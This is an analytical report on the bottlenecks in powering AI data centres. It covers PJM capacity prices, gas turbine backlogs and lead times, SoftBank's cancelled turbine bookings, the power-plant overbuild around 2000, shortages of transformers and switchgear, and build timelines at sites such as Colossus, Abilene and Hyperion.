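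PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, as Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. The estimate was preliminary, and the monitor has a stake in the issue because he has argued for a separate auction for data centres. Still, it illustrates how a forecast of data-centre demand can raise household bills years before the data centres open.

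The latest price would have been much higher without a cap agreed by PJM, FERC and state governors. PJM's simulation puts the uncapped price at $554.72 (Phillips, 2026, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*). Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Utility Dive that the current system fails to bring new capacity online, and warned of an "intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The cap may well discourage investors from starting plants that would open in the 2030s. But it can't explain much of the shortage in 2028, because nobody could have applied, signed an agreement and built a large gas plant in under two years at any price.

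Developers who wanted to react to the July price had also missed PJM's deadline for applications to its current group of projects, which was April 27, eleven weeks before the auction. Apart from a few projects on a fast track, newcomers have to wait for a later group, then one to two years for an agreement, and then for turbines and construction. Projects that already hold agreements can move sooner. PJM counted 46 GW of them in mid-2025, but if two fifths drop out, as has been usual, fewer than 28 GW will be built.

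PJM also plans a one-off purchase of new supply to cover the gap. It has proposed starting the purchase in March 2027, and the supply must be online by June 2032, nearly six years after the auction that revealed the shortage. Some will arrive earlier, but most of the new plants built in response to the 2026 price will probably start between 2029 and 2032. The next regular auction, for the year from June 2029, was due in December 2026. On November 30, consumer advocates asked FERC to postpone it because of the effect of data centres on bills, according to *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* (Monterose, 2026).

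The shortage could also shrink without new power plants. The missing 6,831 MW is less than a quarter of the 30 GW that PJM expected data centres to add to demand by 2030. If enough of those projects turn out to be duplicates, or agree to use less power when demand peaks, PJM can lower its requirement in the next forecast.

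## Gas turbines and new power plants

High auction prices could not get a new gas plant built in PJM by 2028, partly because of the grid queue and partly because of a turbine backlog. A developer with land, money and a signed grid agreement still needs a turbine, and by late 2026 the largest maker had booked deliveries into 2032.

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The largest turbines, called *heavy-duty*, produce up to several hundred megawatts (MW) each. Many power plants use the leftover heat to make steam for a second turbine. This arrangement, called *combined cycle*, produces about 50% more electricity from the same gas. *Aeroderivative* turbines are adapted jet engines, and most produce between 30 and 60 MW.

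GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan together hold more than three quarters of the world market for large turbines, according to *软银季度巨亏1.115万亿日元* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The article also cites JPMorgan estimates that customers would order about 120 GW of gas turbines in 2026, while the world's factories could make only 60 to 70 GW a year.

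### Why factories can't quickly make more

The blades and the rotor are among the hardest parts of a gas turbine to get. The first rows of blades sit in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so foundries cast them from nickel alloys with fine cooling channels inside. Few foundries can do this, and they also supply jet engine makers. The rotor needs large forgings, which are pieces of metal pressed into shape while hot, and few presses are big enough to make them.

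Skilled workers are scarce too. In spring 2026 about 70 people met at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to discuss the turbine supply chain. They expected long-term shortages of workers in precision casting, coatings and repair, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Many turbines installed during the boom around 2000 also need major overhauls now, so suppliers have to repair them while making parts for new turbines.

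GE Vernova made about 3 GW of turbines a quarter until mid-2026 and planned to make 5 GW a quarter, or 20 GW a year, from then on. The company told investors in July that it had started hiring a year earlier so that new workers could train beside experienced ones, and that it expected to have installed about 400 new machines by the end of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026).

In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) described its plan for the next increase, to 24 GW a year, due in 2028. Half of the extra output would come from Belfort in France, which makes an older 90 MW model, and half from Greenville in South Carolina, where a new labour contract allows normal shifts at weekends. In July 2026 the company added a target of 30 GW for 2030. Although it is using only buildings it already owns, the extra turbines come two to four years after each announcement. The castings and forgings for the 2028 increase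 do not arrive until 2027.

GE Vernova isn't short of money. Its Greenville expansion costs $160 million, according to Industrial Info Resources, and the company generated about $10 billion in free cash flow in the first half of 2026, much of it from customers' deposits.

### Reserving a place in the factory

A buyer who isn't ready to order a turbine can pay for a *slot reservation*, which holds a place in the maker's production schedule. GE Vernova converts a reservation into an order only when the project has a firm schedule, including a pipeline and a contractor to build the plant. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations in six to twelve months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

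News reports often count reservations as orders. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) used the June total of 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of reservations, though strictly only the orders are a backlog.

The total grew so fast in 2026 that GE Vernova kept raising its year-end forecast. The January forecast is from Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, the July forecast is from the company's call with investors, and the October forecast is from dpa-AFX (2026).

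| Forecast made | Orders and reservations at the last count | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | about 80 GW | about 100 GW |
| July 2026 | 116 GW | at least 125 GW |
| October 2026 | 122 GW | at least 130 GW |

The forecast rose by 30% in nine months, but the company's expected output for 2026 did not rise. In January it expected shipments in the "high teens" of gigawatts for the year, and the quarterly rates it gave in July add up to about 16 GW.

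At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need 5.8 years to make 116 GW of turbines and 6.5 years to make 130 GW. Its planned expansion would shorten this. If it makes 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW a year from 2030, it will have shipped 101 GW by the end of 2030 and will finish the 130 GW just before the end of 2031. A customer who orders a large turbine in December 2026 will probably receive it in 2032. Bringing it into service can take another 18 months, so it may not generate electricity until 2033.

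The period for which gas turbines are sold out has lengthened by about three years within a single year. Bloomberg's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) reported in January that GE Vernova was sold out through 2028, even though it had already raised production several times.

This long order book would also protect GE Vernova's output if demand for AI fell. Data centres account for about 20% of the capacity under contract. If all of those customers cancelled, 104 GW of the expected 130 GW would remain, enough to keep the factories busy until early 2031 even with the expansion. The company depends on AI for more than these direct orders, because some of the utilities among its other customers want turbines to supply data centres. Still, a pessimistic AI forecast could hardly reduce its output before 2030. It could more easily stop the expansion. An analyst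 at BNP Paribas doubted that the company would expand to the full 30 GW without firm orders for later years (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*).

### Three years or six?

Makers and analysts quoted very different waits for gas turbines in 2026. Jaffe reports the shortest, from the chief executive of Siemens Energy. *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Womack, 2026) reports a longer one from one of the company's American sales executives. *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (S&P Global, 2026) gives the figure from Mitsubishi Power, Mitsubishi's turbine business. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait at six years, according to a summary in *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* (Energy Central, 2026). The Vanguard USA relays the other figures.

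| Who, in 2026 | Wait | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, August | about 3 years | turbines in general |
| Siemens Energy, April | delivery in 2030–2031, so 4 to 5 years | new US orders |
| Mitsubishi Power, June | 5 years or more; signing for 2031–2034 | new installations |
| Wood Mackenzie, February | almost 5 years | average in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, April summary | 6 years | not specified |
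| Electric Power Research Institute, March | over 5 years; 18 to 36 months | large turbines; smaller ones |

Much of the spread in delivery times comes from size, since smaller turbines arrive in about half the time or less. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025, which probably lowers its figure. The company had 69 GW of orders and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in the year, so a new customer would wait about four and a half years at that rate. A three-year wait is plausible only for some models, or for delivery slots that open when other customers choose later dates.

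The quoted wait times also start and end at different points. Most seem to run from order to delivery, while a developer cares about when the plant starts generating. The Wood Mackenzie summary gives a wait of six years but describes the makers as sold out only through 2027. If that is literally true, a maker with free slots in 2028 could deliver in about two years. The six years may include building the plant, or may apply only to the largest models.

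Waits for large turbines look unlikely to start falling by 2027, although Wood Mackenzie expected waits to fall by then as factories expand. Waits will lengthen as long as customers order more than the factories make, and orders in 2026 were nearly twice capacity. In December GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he still expected the company to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which would nearly sell it out through 2032, according to HeadTopics' *GE VERNOVA*.

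Turbine prices have risen faster than output. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt was on course to rise by nearly 50% in 2026, though part of the increase comes from selling more small turbines and extra equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute's figure of about $3,000 per kilowatt is much higher, presumably because it covers a whole plant.

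### Faster sources of power

Developers who can't wait until the 2030s have other options, but the ones available soonest are mostly small or expensive, and the large ones take a long time to come online.

| Option | Example or typical size | Time to first power |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | modules that developers add together, up to hundreds of MW | months to a year |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW each | about 2 to 3½ years, including up to six months on site |
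| Piston engines | 282 MW for a US data centre, ordered in 2025 | from 2027 |
| Solar panels with batteries and backup gas | 100 MW or more | about 2 years |
| Restarted nuclear plant | Crane, Pennsylvania, 835 MW, announced in 2024 | 2027 planned |
| Restarted nuclear plant | Duane Arnold, Iowa, 615 MW, power deal signed in 2025 | early 2029 planned |
| New small reactor | Darlington, Ontario, 300 MW, under construction since spring 2025 | end of 2030 planned |
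| New large reactors | Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia, about 2,200 MW | 10 to 11 years of construction |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, promised Oracle in 2025 that it would power a data centre within 90 days. It planned to be able to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, a tenth of GE Vernova's turbine output. GE Vernova is also developing fuel cells, but its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in December 2025 that industrial production was two to three years away.

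Power-plant piston engines are larger versions of the engines in ships and lorries. Wärtsilä, the Finnish company that sold the 282 MW in the table, can supply them in units under 20 MW, so a developer can start running the first ones while workers install the rest.

Solar power depends less on scarce parts than gas power does. In December 2024 a group of energy researchers and technology analysts estimated that an off-grid data centre in the American south-west could get 44% of its electricity from solar panels at a total cost of about $93 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 from gas turbines alone. At 90% solar, the cost rose to $109. Their design saves fuel, but it needs a lot of land and still uses some scarce gas generators for weeks with little sun.

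Restarting a closed nuclear plant takes about three years if all goes well. Holtec planned to restart its 800 MW Palisades plant in Michigan by the end of 2025 but missed that date. Restarting Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold would add about 2.25 GW, less than GE Vernova's turbine factories make in two months at the new rate. Hardly any other closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

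New reactors take the longest to bring into service. The dates for Darlington start with construction, so they leave out years of planning and licensing. Vogtle's two new reactors entered service about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024. A forecast published in 2026 can lead companies to sign agreements for reactors, but it can't add much nuclear power before the mid-2030s.

### Does on-site generation get round the limit?

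A data centre with its own power plant can start without a full grid connection. Many developers run aeroderivative turbines for the first few years and add heavy-duty turbines when those arrive. Strazik described customers doing this with heavy-duty turbines due to ship in 2030 and 2031 and start up in 2032 and 2033.

Utility Dive (2025) reports that Strazik expected large turbines to win out over on-site mobile generators and fuel cells in the 2030s, because the on-site equipment costs more per megawatt and uses more fuel. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu), fuel costs about $36 per megawatt-hour for a small turbine that needs 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, and about $25 for a large combined-cycle plant that needs 6,300. For a data centre drawing 1 GW all year, the difference is about $95 million.

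An AI company can easily afford a one-gigawatt gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt, or about $3 billion in total. If the data centre's chips cost $30 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, each year they sit idle for lack of power costs $6 billion. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations told analysts in June that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency", especially for data centres.

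Most on-site power plants need turbines or engines from the same factories that supply other buyers. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and shipped 16. At that rate, filling one quarter's orders would take nearly a year. The 16 turbines could produce perhaps 0.6 to 0.8 GW, so a year of deliveries at that rate would power only two or three very large data center campuses.

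A data centre without a grid connection also needs its own backup turbines. If it needs ten turbines to run, it has to buy one or two more for when others fail or need repairs. On the grid, many customers share that reserve.

Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics warned that suppliers may restrict gas when demand peaks in winter (Jolyen, 2026, *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*). He suggested that data centres take a smaller grid connection and use large batteries to cover their own peaks in demand. Gas turbines also pollute the air, and residents and civil-rights groups in Memphis fought xAI over the portable turbines at its Colossus data centre.

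On-site generation lets companies that can pay for it avoid the grid queue, but it makes turbines scarcer for others. The chief executive of Siemens Energy said in August that so much capacity had gone to American data centres that many other customers had put off their decisions. Turbines are shifting from other buyers to AI companies, as phone makers' wafers did. This lets AI computing grow faster than the world's supply of turbines, but only while other buyers are willing to wait.

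### SoftBank's surplus turbines

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that backs OpenAI, reserved over 13 GW of turbines, nearly 50% more than it needed. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy intelligence company Noreva, said that developers effectively had to overbook to get early deliveries.

SoftBank had paid about $9.5 billion in advance for U.S. power generation equipment, starting in April 2025. In November 2026 it announced that it had cut almost 30% of the bookings and lost ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion). Of this loss, ¥457.0 billion was deposits it could not get back and the rest was the cost of changing and settling contracts, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026).

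SoftBank's loss is weak evidence that demand for turbines is falling, although investors read it that way and GE Vernova's shares fell. Financial Times' *SoftBank’s failed bet on gas turbines for AI drove $3.7bn charge* (2026) attributes the loss to ordering too many small turbines while the industry was moving to more efficient models. UA.News' *SoftBank loses over $3bn on gas turbine orders* relays TechCrunch's view that mass cancellations of gas plants are unlikely. Strazik said that GE Vernova's contract with SoftBank covered nearly 8 GW for one site in Ohio and that SoftBank had already paid more than half its value, although deliveries would not pick up until 2028 and 2029.

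If SoftBank gave up 30% of its 13 GW of turbines, it cut about 4 GW, or ten weeks of GE Vernova's output. Makers can sell those production slots to the next customer, so the cancellation changes who gets the turbines but hardly affects how many are built.

Turbine reservations are better evidence of real plans than requests to connect to the grid. SoftBank's advance payments came to about $730 million per gigawatt, almost 15 times the security that Texas asked of data-centre developers. SoftBank still booked 50% more capacity than it needed. If every GE Vernova customer had over-reserved by the same proportion, about 21 GW of the 63 GW reserved in June, or roughly a year's output, would be surplus. That estimate is probably far too high, because a utility replacing one old plant has little reason to reserve extra turbines.

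### The gas-plant boom around 2000

American power companies have overbuilt before, when some writers were predicting that computers would use enormous amounts of electricity. In May 1999 the lawyer Peter Huber and the physicist Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that all computers together used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of all electricity within a decade. If other uses had stayed level, reaching that share would have raised total demand by 74% in ten years, or 5.7% a year.

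Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the numbers that year. Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times what they really used. Koomey's group concluded that he had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold, which reduces the 8% to 1%. In a fuller study in 2001, the Berkeley researchers estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of American electricity, or 3% with telecommunications and electronics manufacturing included.

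Meanwhile, power companies built plants at a record pace. The table uses annual totals from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. It shows the growth in capacity after subtracting plants that closed. Almost all of the new plants burned gas.

| Year | Growth in US generating capacity | Change in electricity sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10 GW | +1.5% |
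| 2000 | 26 GW | +3.3% |
| 2001 | 37 GW | −0.8% |
| 2002 | 57 GW | +2.1% |
| 2003 | 43 GW | +0.8% |
| 2004 | 15 GW | +1.5% |

Over the five years from 2000 to 2004, capacity grew by 23% and electricity sales by only 7%.

Deregulation explains the boom better than computers do. In 1992 Congress made it easier for independent companies to build power plants, and in 1996 FERC ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to these companies. Gas was cheap, and combined-cycle plants used less of it than older designs. Wholesale prices soared in the Midwest in the summer of 1998 and in California in 2000, so owners of new plants could hope for large profits. Independent companies such as Calpine, rather than traditional utilities, built most of the new capacity.

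The dates also limit how much of the construction Huber and Mills's article can have caused. A gas plant took two to three years to plan and build, so when the article appeared, developers must already have committed to most of the plants that opened before mid-2001. Later plants could have been a response to it, but official forecasters never accepted anything close to 5.7% growth.

Computers had a small influence on official forecasts. In its outlook published at the end of 2000, the EIA raised its forecast of growth in electricity demand from 1.3% to 1.8% a year, mainly because it expected faster economic growth, but also because it had reconsidered how much electricity computers and other equipment would use. Even if computers accounted for the entire increase, an extra half a percentage point a year over five years would justify only about 20 GW of extra capacity, while companies added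 177 GW. Some investors may have believed much higher forecasts than the EIA's, but computing is very unlikely to have been the main cause of the construction.

When the boom ended, power companies quickly got into financial trouble, while plant construction wound down more slowly. Electricity sales fell in the recession of 2001. Enron, the largest energy trader, collapsed that December, and lenders became wary of its competitors. The price of gas more than doubled between 1999 and 2003, which made the new plants expensive to run. Calpine lost hundreds of millions of dollars on turbines it had ordered and no longer wanted, and filed for bankruptcy in 2005. Revenue at General Electric's power division, the forerunner of GE Vernova's turbine business, fell by about a fifth in 2003.

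About two thirds of the new capacity arrived in 2002 or later, after sales had fallen. Companies that responded to the high prices of 1998 and 2000 were therefore late, as the cobweb model predicts. But the computing demand that Huber and Mills predicted did not come, so the plants weren't too late for it. Electricity sales in 2009 were only 9% higher than in 1999.

America's combined-cycle plants eventually ran more, because shale drilling had made gas cheap and many coal plants had closed. In 2008 they produced only about 40% of the electricity they could have, according to the EIA, and by 2022 the figure was 57%. By then, many of the original investors had lost their money.

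### Why makers are cautious now

Turbine makers had a second slump in the 2010s. In late 2017 General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business and Siemens announced about 6,900, most of them in its power and gas business. Mitsubishi Power estimates that world demand averaged 30 GW a year in the decade before the pandemic, less than a third of the present level.

The companies are expanding in ways that would cost them little in another slump. GE Vernova pays for new machines from customers' deposits and fits them into its existing factories. It also expects to need some of the extra capacity for spare parts in the mid-2030s, when the turbines it is selling now are due for their first major overhauls. Mitsubishi aims to double its capacity from the 2024 level, but its finance chief said in August that it was not seeking to double its orders straight away.

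Their caution leaves room for other suppliers. Ansaldo Energia of Italy has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market as Equipment Crunch Widens*). Strazik said he had a clear view of how many heavy-duty turbines the industry could make over the next six years, but was much less sure about small ones. If a glut develops, it may therefore begin with small turbines and engines. New suppliers can add these faster, and SoftBank has already found that it bought too many.

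Large turbines ordered at the end of 2026 risk arriving too late to meet the demand they were ordered for, like many of the plants built around 2000. Most will start generating in 2031 or later, while TSMC's chief executive predicted very strong demand for AI chips only until 2029 or 2030. If demand for computing levels off by then, the turbines will still be delivered, and their owners will depend on old coal plants needing replacement or other customers wanting the power.

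## Data-centre construction and electrical equipment

A large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, from the first earthworks to working chips, which is much less than the wait for a heavy-duty gas turbine. Developers can announce a gigawatt of capacity long before they have a customer or a transformer, and much of the capacity promised for a given year does not open in that year. In spring 2026, the gap between promises and construction led to an argument about whether America had lost half of the new data centres due that year.

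### From empty land to working chips

A developer secures land, power and permits before starting construction. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the whole process, from buying land to delivering a data centre, can take more than four years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that, based on Epoch AI's satellite images and permits, large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation.

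Once the permits arrive, builders level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell of the building. Other crews can build the substation at the same time. Its *transformers* lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the site can use. *Switchgear*, a much larger version of a household fuse box, divides the power between circuits and cuts off any that fail.

Workers need a roof before they can fit out the halls, and the chips need power and cooling before anyone can run them. Technicians then connect the server racks to a network and test the whole system. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, or longer if its images show no cooling or power equipment when the roof is finished.

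Fitting out a data centre can take longer than putting up the building. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It put up the shell very quickly, but suppliers delivered equipment late, and in mid-December workers were still installing chillers for the second 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast. Nebius had about 25 MW running at the end of the year instead of the planned 100 MW.

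### Transformers and switchgear

Electrical parts make up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to Techstrong IT, but they can delay the rest of the project. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most critical items took more than a year to arrive. Hitachi Energy, Mitsubishi Electric and GE Vernova had sold out their main equipment lines for the next three to four years. Suppliers quoted delivery times of three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated connector that manufacturers need before they can deliver a large transformer.

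New factories will take years to add supply. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues say expanding production can take two to three years, so a factory approved at the end of 2026 would open between late 2028 and late 2029. Until then, buyers mostly compete for places in the queue by paying in advance, as they do for turbines.

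Some companies still build in well under two years because they order transformers and switchgear while they are planning a site. Some also buy from Chinese makers, often through American brokers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese firm Sieyuan, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Other developers order prefabricated modules, which need fewer skilled workers on site.

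Construction time therefore understates how long a newcomer would need. A company with transformers already on order can respond to a forecast by starting construction now and have chips running in the building within a year and a half. A developer with no orders may wait three or four years for its main electrical equipment, unless it finds a Chinese supplier or pays for earlier delivery.

### Colossus, Abilene and Hyperion

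The table compares four sites by *IT power*, the electricity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add another 20% to 50%. The dates and most of the power figures are estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Meta Hyperion*. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | Work began | First large block of chips | Time taken | IT power in late 2026 |
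|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | September 2024, 139 MW | 4 months | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025, 239 MW | 8 months | 1,246 MW |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025, 103 MW | 16 months | 824 MW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | January 2028 projected, 1,632 MW | 36 months | 0 MW |

xAI says that it was told Colossus 1 would take 24 months and that it finished in 122 days, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Epoch AI's dates roughly support the claim. They put 131 days between the first work on the site and the day when 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were running.

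But xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, in an industrial park that already had heavy-duty utilities, so it did not have to put up a building. It also ran most of its chips on mobile gas generators instead of waiting for the grid. The substation next door supplied 8 MW, according to the city's utility, MLGW. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reports that xAI got its full 150 MW of grid power on 1 May 2025. That was eight months after the chips started and a year after work began, so money and urgency had saved little time on the grid connection.

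Colossus 1 also kept growing after its first 122 days. It reached 340 MW in July 2025, 15 months after work began.

xAI repeated the method at Colossus 2. It started with a building of about a million square feet that dated from 2023, and sent in power from the site of an old power station across the border in Mississippi. In May 2026, Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted about 59 temporary turbines there, and the data centre had no grid power at all. The NAACP, a civil-rights group, and two environmental organisations sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits.

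In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second in the world at about 946 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was first at about 1,037 MW, up from 910 MW in October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. By the end of November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW.

Colossus 1 is famous for being built much faster than other sites, so it shouldn't be treated as typical. Few developers have a large empty building, 100,000 chips on the way and a place to run dozens of turbines. If many developers tried the same approach at once, they would soon run out of mobile turbines.

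Abilene, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, is a better guide to what a rich company can do on open land. Even this site had a head start, because a 200 MW substation from 2022 could power the first two of its eight buildings. The larger substation for the other six did not look nearly complete until January 2026.

For much of Abilene's construction, the number of finished buildings understated its progress, because crews were working on all eight at once. In spring 2026 Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, pointed out in Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All The Data Centers* that nearly two years of work had produced two working buildings and a third with hardly any equipment inside. Oracle's April report of only 200 MW supported his count. On 10 September Oracle announced that it had delivered six buildings.

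The final figure of 824 MW is less certain because it includes the last two buildings, whose opening date Epoch AI estimated by assuming that they took as long to fit out as an earlier one. Opening dates are difficult to determine from satellite images. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI judged that Building 2 was probably running in September 2025, but it later moved the date to December. If its latest estimate is right, Abilene can draw about 1.15 GW including cooling, close to the 1.2 GW that its developer, Crusoe, had planned for 2026.

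Meta started Hyperion seven months after work began at Abilene and is building it on a larger scale. By April 2026, two buildings had finished roofs and much of their cooling. Epoch AI expected the grid equipment for a 1.8 GW load to be ready at the start of December, more than a year before the first phase opens. The opening date comes from a Meta blog post and covers the whole phase, so some chips may run earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI had expected a Hyperion cluster of more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Large projects can therefore run ahead of schedule too, although Meta still has a year of work left.

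### The dispute over 2026

On 1 April 2026, Bloomberg published an article about the American data-centre industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. According to Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026), Bloomberg reported a slowdown in new capacity at the end of 2025 and expected delays or cancellations at nearly half the projects planned for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Bloomberg did not lead with the expected delays and cancellations, but that within days TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and The Register had turned the article into a story about half of all data centres being cancelled.

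The slowdown may have been in announcements. In a passage in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), Zitron describes Wood Mackenzie data showing that a measure of new capacity halved in the same quarter, but warns that the measure counts announced capacity rather than capacity brought online. If Bloomberg relied on the same data, developers were announcing less but not necessarily building less.

The figure of nearly a half came from the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which counted at least 16 GW of large data centres due to open worldwide in 2026. About 5 GW of this was under construction, and 11 GW had only been announced. Since construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, the firm concluded that 30% to 50% of the total was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

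This estimate was generous given Sightline's own numbers. If none of the 11 GW that builders had not visibly started early in the year had opened on time, 69% of the total would have been late. For only 30% to 50% to be late, builders would have to finish between 3 and 6 GW of it on time.

Knuhtsen and colleagues rejected the headline because they track sites individually and had seen little change. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest North American cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers build and rent out. They had never counted most of the projects that had only been announced as 2026 capacity, and expected them in 2028 or later.

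In June 2025, APR Energy announced one such project, a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase due in early 2026. The company was still looking for a developer and customers at the time. Announcements like this are attempts at self-fulfilling forecasts, made in the hope that a promised opening date will attract the tenants and money needed to build.

The two sides therefore agree that most projects that were only announcements in early 2026 would not open that year. Sightline calls them late, while Knuhtsen and colleagues say nobody should ever have believed the opening dates. Their real disagreement is about how much was under construction.

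| Source | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, early 2026 | due in 2026, worldwide | 16 GW |
| Sightline Climate, early 2026 | of that, under construction | 5 GW |
| Sightline figures used by Bloomberg | due in 2026, US only | about 12 GW |
| Sightline figures used by Bloomberg | of that, under construction | about 5 GW |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 | under construction by the two largest cloud companies for themselves | more than 5 GW |
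| Epoch AI, end of November 2026 | IT power at 99 AI data centres | 15.7 GW |

Knuhtsen and colleagues are probably right that Sightline missed a lot of construction, since they found more at two companies than Sightline found in the whole country. But their figure, unlike Sightline's, may include buildings due in 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecasts, and a forecast that stays the same for six months can still be wrong. The article counts SemiAnalysis's prediction of 1.7 GW for the cloud company CoreWeave at the end of 2026 as a success, but 1.7 GW was CoreWeave's own target and the year was only half over.

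A full count of the capacity opened in 2026 won't be possible until the year ends. Epoch AI's figure of 15.7 GW includes capacity that opened in earlier years, so it doesn't show how much opened in 2026. The largest sites offer a partial test. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five data centres, each with a different operator, to reach one gigawatt during the year.

By the end of November, three sites had reached a gigawatt if cooling is included: Colossus 2, New Carlisle and, by Epoch AI's estimate, Abilene. The next largest were Meta's Prometheus, with 676 MW of IT power, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, with 636 MW. Even if cooling and other equipment added 40%, both would remain below a gigawatt. Colossus 2 was also late, taking between 13 and 16 months to reach a gigawatt instead of the forecast 12.

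The test supports neither headline. Nobody cancelled these five data centres, and together they were running more than 4 GW of hardware. But with a month left, two had not reached the expected size, even though some of the world's richest companies were building them. The dispute also had little to do with equipment orders, because most cancelled projects had never placed any and so freed few transformers for other buyers.

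### How much of 2027 is already under construction?

As of April 2026, Sightline counted 21.5 GW of capacity announced for 2027, of which about 6.3 GW (29%) was under construction, according to CleanTechnica. Builders still had time to start more, because sites take 12 to 18 months to build and those started between mid-2026 and the end of the year could open before the end of 2027. By December 2026 that time had nearly run out, so almost everything that will open in 2027 should already be visible from above.

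Announcements have been a poor guide to how much capacity opens. The data company SynMax found that nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 GW, had once claimed 2026 opening dates, but later put the likely number at around 200 projects and 10 GW. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast that 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. If a third of Sightline's 21.5 GW opens in 2027, as SynMax's 2026 figures would suggest, the total will be about 7 GW. At Goldman Sachs' rates, it will be 11 to 13 GW.

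Both results may be too low because Sightline's list is incomplete. Goldman Sachs expects the power demand of American data centres to rise by 35 GW, from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, after allowing for delays. Sightline's list for 2026 and 2027 comes to 37.5 GW only if every project opens on time, so Goldman Sachs must be counting many more projects or expecting existing data centres to use much more power.

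Construction is a much better sign that a data centre will eventually open, but the opening date can still slip. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Core Scientific, which was fitting out buildings for CoreWeave, planned to begin deliveries in the first half of 2025 and have 250 MW ready by the end of the year. In late October, several of its buildings in Denton, Texas, still had no chillers. The company had run into trouble with permits, bad weather and a redesign for newer Nvidia chips.

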